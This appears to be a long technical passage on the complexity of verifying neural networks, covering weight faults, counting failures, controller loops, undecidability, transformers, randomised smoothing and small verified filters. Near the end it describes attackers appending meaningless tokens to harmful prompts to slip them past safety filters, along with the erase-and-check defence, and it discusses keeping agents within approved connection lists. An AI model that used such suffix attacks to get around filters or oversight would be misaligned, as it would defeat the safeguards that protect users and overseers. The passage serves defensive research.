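Wurm's proof builds on the same kind of component and shows that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even for identity networks. ∃ℝ, short for "existential theory of the reals", is the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is contained in PSPACE. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no mixed-integer linear program of polynomial size can express the weight-fault problem in general.

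More precise hardware does not remove this difficulty. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerance must be below 1/P¹⁰, or any other fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Proving that a ReLU network is safe under all such faults is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ. Whether this also holds for identity networks is open.

The construction needs weights that the network uses on two connections, like q in the example. Such sharing is normal in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every weight belongs to only one connection and has its own tolerance. A short argument, which is not a published theorem, places this case in NP. Suppose a weight θ between l and h multiplies a value v, and call the product p. The possible products are given by

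l · v ≤ p ≤ h · v if v ≥ 0

h · v ≤ p ≤ l · v if v ≤ 0

Both cases are linear. Any solution with v ≠ 0 gives a permitted weight θ = p/v, which cannot cause a conflict elsewhere because no other connection uses θ. If v = 0, any permitted weight works. A certificate therefore only has to list the sign of each value and the activation pattern of any ReLU nodes, and one linear program can then check whether a solution with those signs and that pattern exists.

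The problem without shared weights is still NP-hard, however small the tolerance δ is. Each variable gets an input x between −1 and 1. One connection has a weight of exactly 1 and outputs x, and another has a weight within δ of 1 and outputs p. The difference p − x is at most δ|x|, so requiring p − x = δ forces x to be −1 or 1. Linear inequalities on the outputs can then encode the clauses.

This argument also yields some easy cases. An identity network needs two linear programs if only one weight is uncertain and the network uses it on one connection. If all inputs are at least 0, as pixel values are, and every hidden node is a ReLU node, then weights multiply only nonnegative values. There are no signs to guess, so 2ᵏ linear programs cover all faults within the tolerances. If weights are shared, a verifier can treat each use as independent, and its proofs will still be valid, though it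 may raise false alarms.

Bit flips are easier to handle than continuous tolerances because there are finitely many of them. Suppose the earlier image classifier has identity nodes in its hidden layer instead, and each of its 15,880 weights is stored in 8 bits. There are then 127,040 possible single-bit flips, and checking robustness for ten classes takes nine linear programs per flip. At 1 millisecond per program, that is about 19 minutes. For any constant number of flips and any constant k, the total time is polynomial.

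### How many inputs break the rule

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a network that fails on one input in a billion from one that fails on half of them. With k = 0, checking whether any input in a box pushes the output past a threshold is trivial, but computing the exact share of the box that does so is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that count certificates, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting them also determines whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

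Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved a hardness result of this kind in 1988, and it can be derived from subset sums. Let V(b) be the share of inputs between 0 and 1 for which a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d ≤ b, where the weights are positive whole numbers. For a set S of inputs, let a(S) be the sum of their weights and |S| their number. Counting the overlaps with alternating signs gives

d! · a₁ ⋯ a_d · V(b) = the sum of (−1)^|S| · (b − a(S))ᵈ over all S with a(S) ≤ b

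With weights 1 and 2 and b = 2, the right side is 2² − 1² − 0² = 3. Dividing by 2! · 1 · 2 = 4 gives V = 3/4.

For b between the whole numbers T and T + 1, the list of sets S stays the same, so the right side is a polynomial in b. Its leading coefficient is the number of sets on the list with an even number of inputs minus the number with an odd number. The exact values of V at d + 1 points b in this interval determine that coefficient. Subtracting the coefficient for the interval from T − 1 to T leaves the same even-minus-odd count, but only over the sets whose weights add up to exactly T.

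We can remove the signs by adding a number M, larger than the sum of all the weights, to each weight. A set then has the total T + jM only if it has exactly j inputs and its original weights add up to T, so all sets with this total have the same sign. Repeating the calculation for every j gives the number of subsets that add up to T, and computing this number is #P-complete.

Wurm expects the counting versions of several verification problems to be #P-complete for ReLU networks. The argument above shows that exact counting is hard even without ReLU nodes. It is easy when there are few inputs, because the formula has only 2ᵈ terms for d inputs, or 32 for five.

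Sampling gives an approximate answer for networks of any size. Choose n inputs at random from the box, run the network on each, and record the fraction that break the rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this fraction differs from the true share by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

To derive this, let p be the true share of inputs that break the rule, and let X be 1 − p if a random input breaks the rule and −p otherwise. X has mean 0 and lies in an interval of length 1, so the average of e^(sX) is at most e^(s²/8) for every s. For n independent samples these factors multiply, so the probability that the X values sum to at least nε is at most e^(ns²/8 − snε) for positive s. Setting s = 4ε gives e^(−2nε²), and the factor of 2 accounts for errors in the other direction.

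For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, n must be ln(2 × 10⁶)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 72,500. This number does not depend on how many inputs, weights or ReLU nodes the network has.

The estimate cannot rule out rare failures. If 72,500 samples contain no violation, the true share is below about 0.02% at the same level of confidence, but not necessarily zero. The 1.5 million simulated encounters for the aircraft system would limit it to about 1 in 100,000 if they had been independent random draws from the encounters of interest. A linear program can find violations that sampling would practically never hit. For example, if 784 inputs each lie between 0 and 1 and the output is forbidden when the inputs sum to at least 783.5, violations fill less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the box. A linear program still finds one immediately.

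A bound on k also makes it easier to estimate how often rare failures occur. For each activation pattern, the inputs that break a linear rule form a convex region. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed in 1991 that a randomised algorithm can estimate the volume of a convex region to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Adding the estimates for all 2ᵏ patterns gives the share of violations to within the same percentage, however small that share is. This takes polynomial time for constant k, although computing the share exactly is #P-hard even for k = 0.

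## Small networks that run in a loop

A controller computes a command, the system it controls (the plant) moves to a new state, and the controller reads that state to compute the next command. Safety depends on the whole sequence of states, because a command that looks harmless can lead to a collision ten steps later. Verification can still be done in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes and the number of steps are both constant. If the loop has no step limit, there is a fixed network for which no algorithm can decide reachability.

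### Unrolling the loop

Take a water tank whose level x rises by 0.1 per step, and a controller with one ReLU node that drains ReLU(x − 0.5). The next level is

x′ = x + 0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The level starts between 0.4 and 0.8 and must never exceed 0.9. To check T steps, we can chain T copies of the controller, with identity nodes that compute each new level and pass it to the next copy. This gives an ordinary feedforward network with kT ReLU nodes and 2^(kT) activation patterns. The copies share weights, but a node can be active at one step and inactive at the next, so the pattern needs a separate entry for each copy of the node.

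With k = 20 and T = 10, there are 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.6 · 10⁶⁰. The method is still polynomial in N when k and T are both constant, or when k is constant and T is at most a constant times log N. If T grows in proportion to N, the method is no longer guaranteed to be polynomial. Counting linear regions doesn't restore the guarantee. With L hidden layers of n nodes and d state variables, T passes act like LT layers, so the bound on the number of regions becomes n^(LTd).

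Repeating the tent-shaped function from the section on narrow networks produces this exponential growth, even though the function has only one node that switches between active and inactive for inputs from 0 to 1.

Control engineers often also require every run to reach a goal region within T steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a system safe if it meets this requirement and no run enters an unsafe state. A counterexample to the goal requirement is a run whose T + 1 states, including the first, all lie outside the region. If s inequalities describe the region, each of these states must violate at least one of them, which gives s^(T+1) combinations to check for each pattern.

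### How the cost depends on the step limit

Bournez and colleagues study networks of width 4 whose four outputs, all between 0 and 1, become the next four inputs. They ask whether at least one starting point in a given region reaches a target region within T passes. The answer depends on how T is specified.

If T is written in unary, where 1,000 takes a thousand marks, the problem is NP-complete. In binary, 1,000 takes ten digits, so a short input can specify exponentially many passes, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXP is provably larger than P, so the binary version has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

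With no step limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. If a program H always predicted this correctly, we could write a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program.

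### How a network imitates a computer

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite list of states. At each step it reads the cell, writes a symbol there, changes state and moves the head one cell to the left or right. The network stores all of this in four numbers:

- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest cell.
- x₂ holds the machine's state in its first few digits, followed by the tape from the head onwards.
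- x₃ is working space.
- x₄ flags invalid inputs.

The tape cells use the base-4 digits 1 and 3, as in the single-pass construction. Leaving out the state digits, suppose x₁ is 0.13 in base 4 (7/16) and x₂ is 0.31 in base 4 (13/16). If the machine reads the 3, writes a 1 and moves right, the network computes

x₁′ = (x₁ + 1)/4 = 23/64, which is 0.113 in base 4

x₂′ = 4x₂ − 3 = 1/4, which is 0.1 in base 4

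The update is affine for each combination of state and symbol, and ReLU nodes select the update that applies. The network carries out one machine step in a constant number of passes. Its size depends on the machine, but not on the length of the tape or the number of steps.

The starting region is a box, and almost none of its points are valid tapes. No ReLU network can map every point in the box to a valid tape while still mapping different tapes to different outputs. ReLU networks are continuous and there is a gap between any two valid tapes, so a network that maps the whole box to valid tapes must be constant on it.

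The network therefore checks each digit when the head reaches it. An error term is 0 if the digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise, and x₄ becomes the larger of its old value and this term. For example, x₁ = 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit is invalid and the error is 1/2, so x₄ rises to at least 1/2 and never falls. The target region requires x₄ = 0, so a run from this start cannot reach it. An invalid digit that the head never reaches does not affect the result, because replacing it with a valid one would not change the run.

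### One fixed network is enough

A universal Turing machine reads the description of any program and its input, then runs the program. Bournez and colleagues point out that applying their construction to such a machine gives a single fixed network that simulates every Turing machine on every input. Only the starting point varies, so the number of ReLU nodes, k, is constant. An algorithm that could decide whether a given starting point ever leads this network to the target would solve the halting problem, so keeping k constant does not make the question decidable when the loop has no step limit.

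The theorem about the three kinds of step limit lets the network vary with the machine. A short argument from the same construction shows that the NP-hardness for T in unary also holds for a fixed network. The argument uses a machine that reads a formula followed by a list of truth values, and accepts if the values satisfy the formula. This machine is the same for every formula, so its network is too. The starting box fixes the digits that encode the formula and leaves the later digits free, so some start in the box leads to acceptance within a polynomial number of passes exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

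So even for one network with constant k, reachability within T passes is NP-complete when T is written in unary. For loops, the product kT needs to be small.

### Networks that count

Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability is undecidable for a plant controlled by a neural network. Some plants are complex enough to make the problem undecidable without a controller, so the proof uses the simplest possible plant, whose next state is the controller's command. The problem is undecidable even with this plant, a single starting state, and a network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The target need only require that one output equal a given constant.

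The network simulates a two-counter machine, a numbered list of instructions with two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it (unless it is 0), or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. Marvin Minsky proved that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

The three state variables are the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁. For each line ℓ, a few nodes compute a number a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise:

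q = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1)

a = ReLU(q − 2 · ReLU(q − 1))

An instruction to increase c₀ then adds a to c₀, which changes the counter only if the instruction's line is the current one. An instruction to decrease c₀ replaces it with ReLU(c₀ − a). For a jump, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if the line is current and the counter is 0. Every program starts with both counters at 0, and a longer program needs a larger network, so k is not constant in this proof.

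One hidden layer is also enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs. The layers of the original network then sit side by side in one wide layer. Each pass moves the values forward by one original layer, so seven passes compute what the original network computes in one pass.

For many plants the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure always detects a reachable target but may run forever when the target is unreachable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for plants that a finite automaton can recognise from the binary digits of the states and commands. These include plants with several modes, each with its own linear update, and linear conditions for changing mode. Such plants can describe adaptive cruise control. The procedure checks one step, then two, and so on, so it eventually detects every unsafe system. No procedure can confirm every safe system, because running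 it alongside the first would decide the problem, which is undecidable.

### Finite horizons, rounding and noise

The undecidability results do not apply to real controllers, which run for a limited time on hardware with limited precision. The counters have to hold arbitrarily large numbers, and the tape needs arbitrarily many digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for only 26 tape cells. Bournez and colleagues also note that each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4.

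The problem is still hard with these limits. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies the repeated application of continuous piecewise affine functions, the kind of function that ReLU networks compute. With two or more state variables, reachability within a step limit written in unary is NP-complete. If the system has no step limit but rounds every state variable down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after each step, with n in unary, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This second problem is decidable because there are finitely many states, so every run eventually repeats, but five variables with 24 binary digits each have about 10³⁶ possible states.

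The effect of noise is less well understood, and Bazille and colleagues did not know the complexity of the problem when each step may deviate slightly from the function. For a fixed number of steps, bounded noise is easy to include because it adds variables to each linear program but no new activation patterns. Noise could, however, break a simulation that relies on exact digits. Bournez and colleagues believe that a loop that never magnifies differences between states avoids the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they leave this open.

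### Proving safety for any number of steps

Some loops are easy to verify without unrolling. In the tank, a level between 0 and 0.5 leads to one between 0.1 and 0.6, and a level between 0.5 and 0.8 leads to exactly 0.6. A level between 0 and 0.8 therefore stays in that range at the next step. The tank starts in this range, so it never overflows. This proof involves two activation patterns, while unrolling 1,000 steps would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

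A region that the system can't leave is called an invariant. If the plant is linear and r linear inequalities describe the region, the enumeration method can check that it is an invariant with r · 2ᵏ linear programs. When k is constant, checking a proof of safety for an unlimited number of steps therefore takes polynomial time.

Someone still has to find the invariant, and some safe loops have no invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If every safe loop had one, an algorithm could decide whether a loop is safe by checking all possible invariants one after another while also searching for a counterexample. One of the two searches would always succeed, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

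*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for proving that a system settles at a desired resting state. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at that state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step within a suitable region around the resting state, the system approaches it. The verifier checks that V(x′) − V(x) is below a small tolerance, where x is the current state and x′ the next. The tolerance is needed because V can't fall further at the resting state. The check runs the controller once. If V is a network with k_V ReLU nodes, the check also runs V twice, for x and x′, so the total is k + 2k_V nodes.

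### What closed-loop verifiers can prove

Many closed-loop verifiers compute a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step, then repeat the calculation from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. But the sets usually also include states the system cannot reach, and this excess can build up over repeated steps.

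For example, suppose the tank's level x is between 0.4 and 0.8. Then x + 0.1 is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the controller drains between 0 and 0.3. Treating these two ranges as independent gives a next level between 0.2 and 0.9, when it is really between 0.5 and 0.6. A second step gives a range from −0.1 to 1.0, although the real level is exactly 0.6. The calculation raises a false alarm because it does not account for a fuller tank draining faster.

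Verifiers reduce this error by expressing later states in terms of the starting state. Akinwande and colleagues join all the steps into one graph and pass linear bounds through it, which preserves the connections between steps. If the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits on either the state of a controller node or the range of a variable in the plant's equations. They still regard scalability as the central obstacle. Exact mixed-integer methods don't scale to large networks, and methods that propagate sets lose too much precision.

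*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers, and most of the plants were nonlinear. The table shows some of the results, along with the number of commands each controller issues during the period checked.

| Benchmark | Controller | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
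| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 nodes | 50 | four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Steering a unicycle to a goal | 1 hidden layer of 500 nodes | 50 | three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 hidden layers of 64 nodes | 30 | two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 hidden layers of 64 nodes | 30 | four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
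| Quadrotor altitude | 3 hidden layers of 64 nodes | 50 | two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 nodes | 40 | no tool solved it |

Unrolling the unicycle controller gives 25,000 hidden nodes, far too many for enumeration. The tools succeeded partly because the starting sets are small. The unicycle starts in a square with sides of 0.05, about ten units from its goal. For the quadrotor, the slower tool had to divide the starting set into 1,024 boxes. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, so the difference in time comes from training, which used whole sets of states instead of single points for the robust one.

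Frequent commands make verification harder. In one benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart by issuing 500 commands in ten seconds. The only proof, by the tool CORA, shrinks each of the starting set's four dimensions to 40% of its original size, so it covers less than 3% of the original volume. The docking benchmark remains unsolved because its safety rule is nonlinear.

The results also depend on how each tool models the loop. The tool immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, while the other three assume that it holds each command until it issues the next one. On a pendulum benchmark, those three proved the property and immrax found a violation.

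Another benchmark covers vertical aircraft collision avoidance. Every second, one of nine networks with 100 ReLU nodes each issues an advisory, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. After each advisory, the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations. When the pilot always chose the middle one, the tools proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations for 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, the tools proved safety only for 19.5.

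The violations at the two fastest descents don't show that the networks gave bad advice. An aircraft 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration allowed. The tools checked only the two fixed rules, so the proofs don't cover the full specification, which allows the pilot a new choice every second, or up to 59,049 sequences in ten seconds. Always moving closer to the intruder is not necessarily the worst sequence, because each choice can also change the next advisory.

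## Safety properties of large networks

A large language model has far more nonlinear nodes than the networks that verifiers can handle. It also contains attention layers and smooth activation functions, so fixing an activation pattern no longer reduces verification to a linear program. A verifier also needs a formal statement of the property to prove, and nobody has written one for most of the properties people want from such models.

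### Size

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from December 2024, processes each token (a word or piece of a word) in 61 layers. Outside attention, three of these layers have 18,432 nonlinear nodes each. The other 58 each have 257 groups of 2,048 nodes and use nine of those groups for each token. The model therefore has about 30.6 million such nodes, and about 1.1 million of them act on each token.

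VGGNet16, the largest network in the earlier table of competition results, has about 13.6 million ReLU nodes, so DeepSeek-V3 is the smaller problem on a single token. However, a node can behave differently for each token, so a verifier has to treat it as a separate node each time, as when unrolling a loop. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1.1 billion nodes, about 83 times as many as VGGNet16. Even if 99.99% of them were stable, about 110,000 could still switch.

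The VGGNet16 queries were feasible partly because some of them allowed only one pixel to change. Manino and colleagues note that verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million nodes, but that scaling beyond a few million is still difficult.

### Attention

Language models are transformers, a type of network in which tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives scores s₁, …, s_K, which the softmax function turns into weights:

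aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The result is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K of the values.

The queries, keys and values in attention all depend on the input, so each score contains products of unknowns. Softmax then turns the scores into weights using exponentials and a division, and these weights multiply the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement (2026)* gives these products and the softmax as the reasons why transformers are harder to verify than classic networks. DeepSeek-V3 also multiplies the output of each smooth node by another weighted sum, so replacing the smooth nodes with ReLU nodes would still leave quadratic terms.

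Verifiers can bound these operations instead of solving them exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) improves one such bound, the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of fixed numbers c₁, …, c_K when each score lies in a known range. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. There are 2ᴷ such combinations, but the algorithm needs to check only K + 1. It sorts the numbers and, for each m from 0 to K, gives the m smallest their highest scores and the others their lowest.

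For example, if the numbers are 0, 1 and 2 and each e^(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2, the four candidates give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the minimum is 0.75.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.03. For a model with 49 tokens that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. For a model with 16 tokens that classifies all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The bounds for the whole network are still loose because the method treats the scores as independent, although they all come from the same image.

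### Exact answers with exponentials

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has no linear pieces, so no finite list of activation patterns describes it exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact verification with such functions is equivalent to a question posed by Alfred Tarski. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical operators and eˣ. Such an algorithm exists for statements without eˣ.

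The equivalence covers networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which outputs ln(ReLU(z) + 1). With NLReLU, linear specifications can express exponentials and products. If x is at least 1, an NLReLU node with input x − 1 outputs ln x, so requiring ln x − y = 0 forces x = eʸ. With three such nodes, requiring ln x + ln y − ln z = 0 forces z = xy.

In April 2026, Bollig still described the answer to Tarski's question as unknown. *Verisig (2018)* notes that the answer is "yes" if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. The paper also proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on their parameters.

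Allowing a small tolerance removes this difficulty. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the verifier must answer "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid, GELU or Swish activations, the last two of which are common in language models. With this tolerance, verifying networks with these smooth activations is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

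Enumeration is also possible for a few smooth nodes if some approximation error is allowed. Between −8 and 8, 56 straight pieces approximate the sigmoid to within 0.001, and two constant pieces cover the rest. Three sigmoid nodes then require 58³, or about 195,000, linear programs, and five require about 660 million, compared with 32 for five ReLU nodes. This calculation is not a published theorem, and the approximation needs more pieces if later weights magnify the error.

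### Texts of any length

Unlike a feedforward network, which has a fixed number of inputs, a transformer can read texts of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer accepts any text. Their transformers read the whole text and then accept or reject it. They use hardmax attention, which divides the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score and ignores the others.

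Whether a given transformer accepts any text is undecidable. The proof uses tiles that must fit next to their neighbours in a triangular grid. No algorithm can always decide whether a triangle of some size has a valid tiling with a given first and last tile. A text can list the tiles row by row, and a transformer can use attention to find each tile's neighbours and accept exactly the valid tilings, so deciding whether it accepts any text would also decide whether a valid tiling exists.

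The problem becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length n. It is NP-complete if n is written in unary, because the text is a short certificate, and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary. Every deployed model has a maximum number of tokens in its context, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it directly.

The 2024 paper left open whether softmax attention also makes the problem undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, even with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Attention with equal weights can compute p, the fraction of tokens that are the letter a. ReLU nodes can then output p at every b and 0 elsewhere. Averaging these outputs gives p times the fraction of tokens that are b.

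Transformers can therefore test whether the letter counts in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a text with three a's and two b's satisfies x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's, since 9 − 8 = 1. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one text.

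Limiting arithmetic precision makes the problem decidable but can leave it extremely hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers whose attention selects exactly one token. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. Some of these transformers have size polynomial in n, but the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. The paper describes transformers as "largely out of reach" of practical verification.

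Models that generate text also read their own output, which creates a loop. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine by writing intermediate steps. The proof for arbitrary inputs uses encodings of the distance between tokens. If the number of steps is unlimited, questions about the final output are undecidable, as they are for the loops in the previous section.

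*From Transformers to Weighted Automata (2026)* approximates the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numerical weights on its transitions, and bounds the error. The aim is to avoid analysing the transformer directly. The guarantees apply to a restricted architecture, and the automaton could be very large. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some of the transformers they study, the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger, though an approximation might need far fewer states.

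### Properties without a formal statement

A hospital might want a proof that a classifier never overlooks a broken bone. Sälzer and Lange point out that linear inequalities over pixels can't express "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture". One reason is that a list of linear inequalities describes a convex set, so if several pictures satisfy the list, their average does too. If 1,000 pictures show the same bone, each with a thin crack in a different place, then each crack has a thousandth of its original contrast in the average picture. The cracks are invisible, but the average would still meet the specification for a fractured bone.

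Combining many lists of inequalities with "or" can describe sets that are not convex, but someone still has to find the right inequalities. The specification could use a second neural network to recognise fractures, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

Some safety properties of a network are easy to state, while others of the same network are not. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, consider a network that detects bots among the accounts of a social network. One rule requires it to flag every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute, which can be stated with one inequality on an input and one on the output. Another rule concerns "humanly impossible activity" and is harder to state, because someone would first have to define that phrase in terms of the measured features.

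For a language model agent, which runs commands on a computer, an important rule might be that it must never attack a real outside system. A formal statement would need:

- a description of all possible inputs, including files and replies from other machines;
- a model of what each command does, including its effects on remote software;
- a definition of "outside", such as a list of the systems the operator controls;
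- a definition of "attack" that distinguishes unauthorised access from permitted tests.

The last two depend on facts that may not appear in the model's input. Whether a scan for weaknesses is a routine test or part of an attack can depend on what the machine's owner has agreed to. If a real network and a simulation send identical text, a model that sees only this text can't treat them differently.

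A simpler rule is that the agent may connect only to addresses on an approved list. This rule is precise enough to prove, but following it is not the same as not attacking anyone. The agent could still use an approved machine to attack someone else, and connecting to an unlisted address is not necessarily an attack.

### Robustness near sampled inputs

Specifying local robustness does not require defining a fracture. A radiologist only has to label one X-ray, which serves as the fixed reference input.

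Proofs for a random sample also support an estimate for new X-rays. If a verifier proves that the classifier is correct and robust on 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share between 85.7% and 94.3% with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to X-rays from the same source and depends on the labels, since a fracture that the radiologist missed can lead to a valid proof of the wrong answer. Proving correct behaviour on all X-rays would require a definition of correctness that covers unlabelled X-rays.

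### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove local robustness for large networks of any architecture because it only needs to run them. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, a program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input. It runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. If the network chooses this class with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier is robust within a Euclidean distance of

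σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that chooses the class with probability p. Moving the input by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise by r. The network that loses the most probability is one that chooses the class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input, so the new probability is

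Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the number or type of nodes in the network.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified and robust within a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by only about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

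The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original network, and sampling leaves a small chance of error. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. More noise increases the distance but hides more of the image. The method also doesn't solve the specification problem, because it still proves only that nearby inputs get the same answer.

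### A small verified component beside a large network

Engineers can also leave the large network unverified and check its decisions with a small component. Take the water tank from the previous section, whose level x rises by 0.1 per step. A large network now proposes how much to drain, d, and a filter with one ReLU node drains

d + ReLU(x − 0.7 − d)

If the node is active, the next level is exactly 0.8. If it is inactive, d is at least x − 0.7, so the next level, x + 0.1 − d, is at most 0.8. Two linear programs can confirm this with d as a free variable. The proof therefore holds for every proposal, whatever the size or architecture of the network that makes it.

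However, the filter needs a correct reading of the level and a drain that responds to its commands. If another large network estimates the level from a camera image, the proof depends on that estimate being correct. The filter also enforces only the rule it was built for, so this one prevents overflow but would not stop the large network from emptying the tank.

An agent's list of approved addresses works similarly. A separate program checks every requested connection against the list, so engineers can verify that program without analysing the language model. They also have to show that the agent can't change the list or open a connection that bypasses the program. These questions concern ordinary software and network settings, and they are easier to state than a question about the model's intentions.

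Filters can also check prompts, but attackers sometimes add meaningless tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the filter on the prompt and on versions without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request by itself, the method also catches that request with any suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

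For d = 20, this takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert the extra tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ versions to check. The guarantee also fails for any harmful request that the filter doesn't recognise even without the extra tokens. Checking more versions makes the method more likely to reject a harmless prompt.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

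Interpretability research studies how a trained network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used this understanding to shorten proofs of lower bounds on small transformers' accuracy over all possible inputs. The transformers learned to output the largest of K numbers, so a correct answer had an exact definition.

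If an input has K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. Each additional number in the input multiplies that count by 64. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which is to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof then only has to bound how much the other numbers can interfere with that mechanism.

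Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the model improved the bounds. The main difficulty was the part of the model's computation that had no apparent structure. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof that bounds each error separately has to allow for a total of 1.

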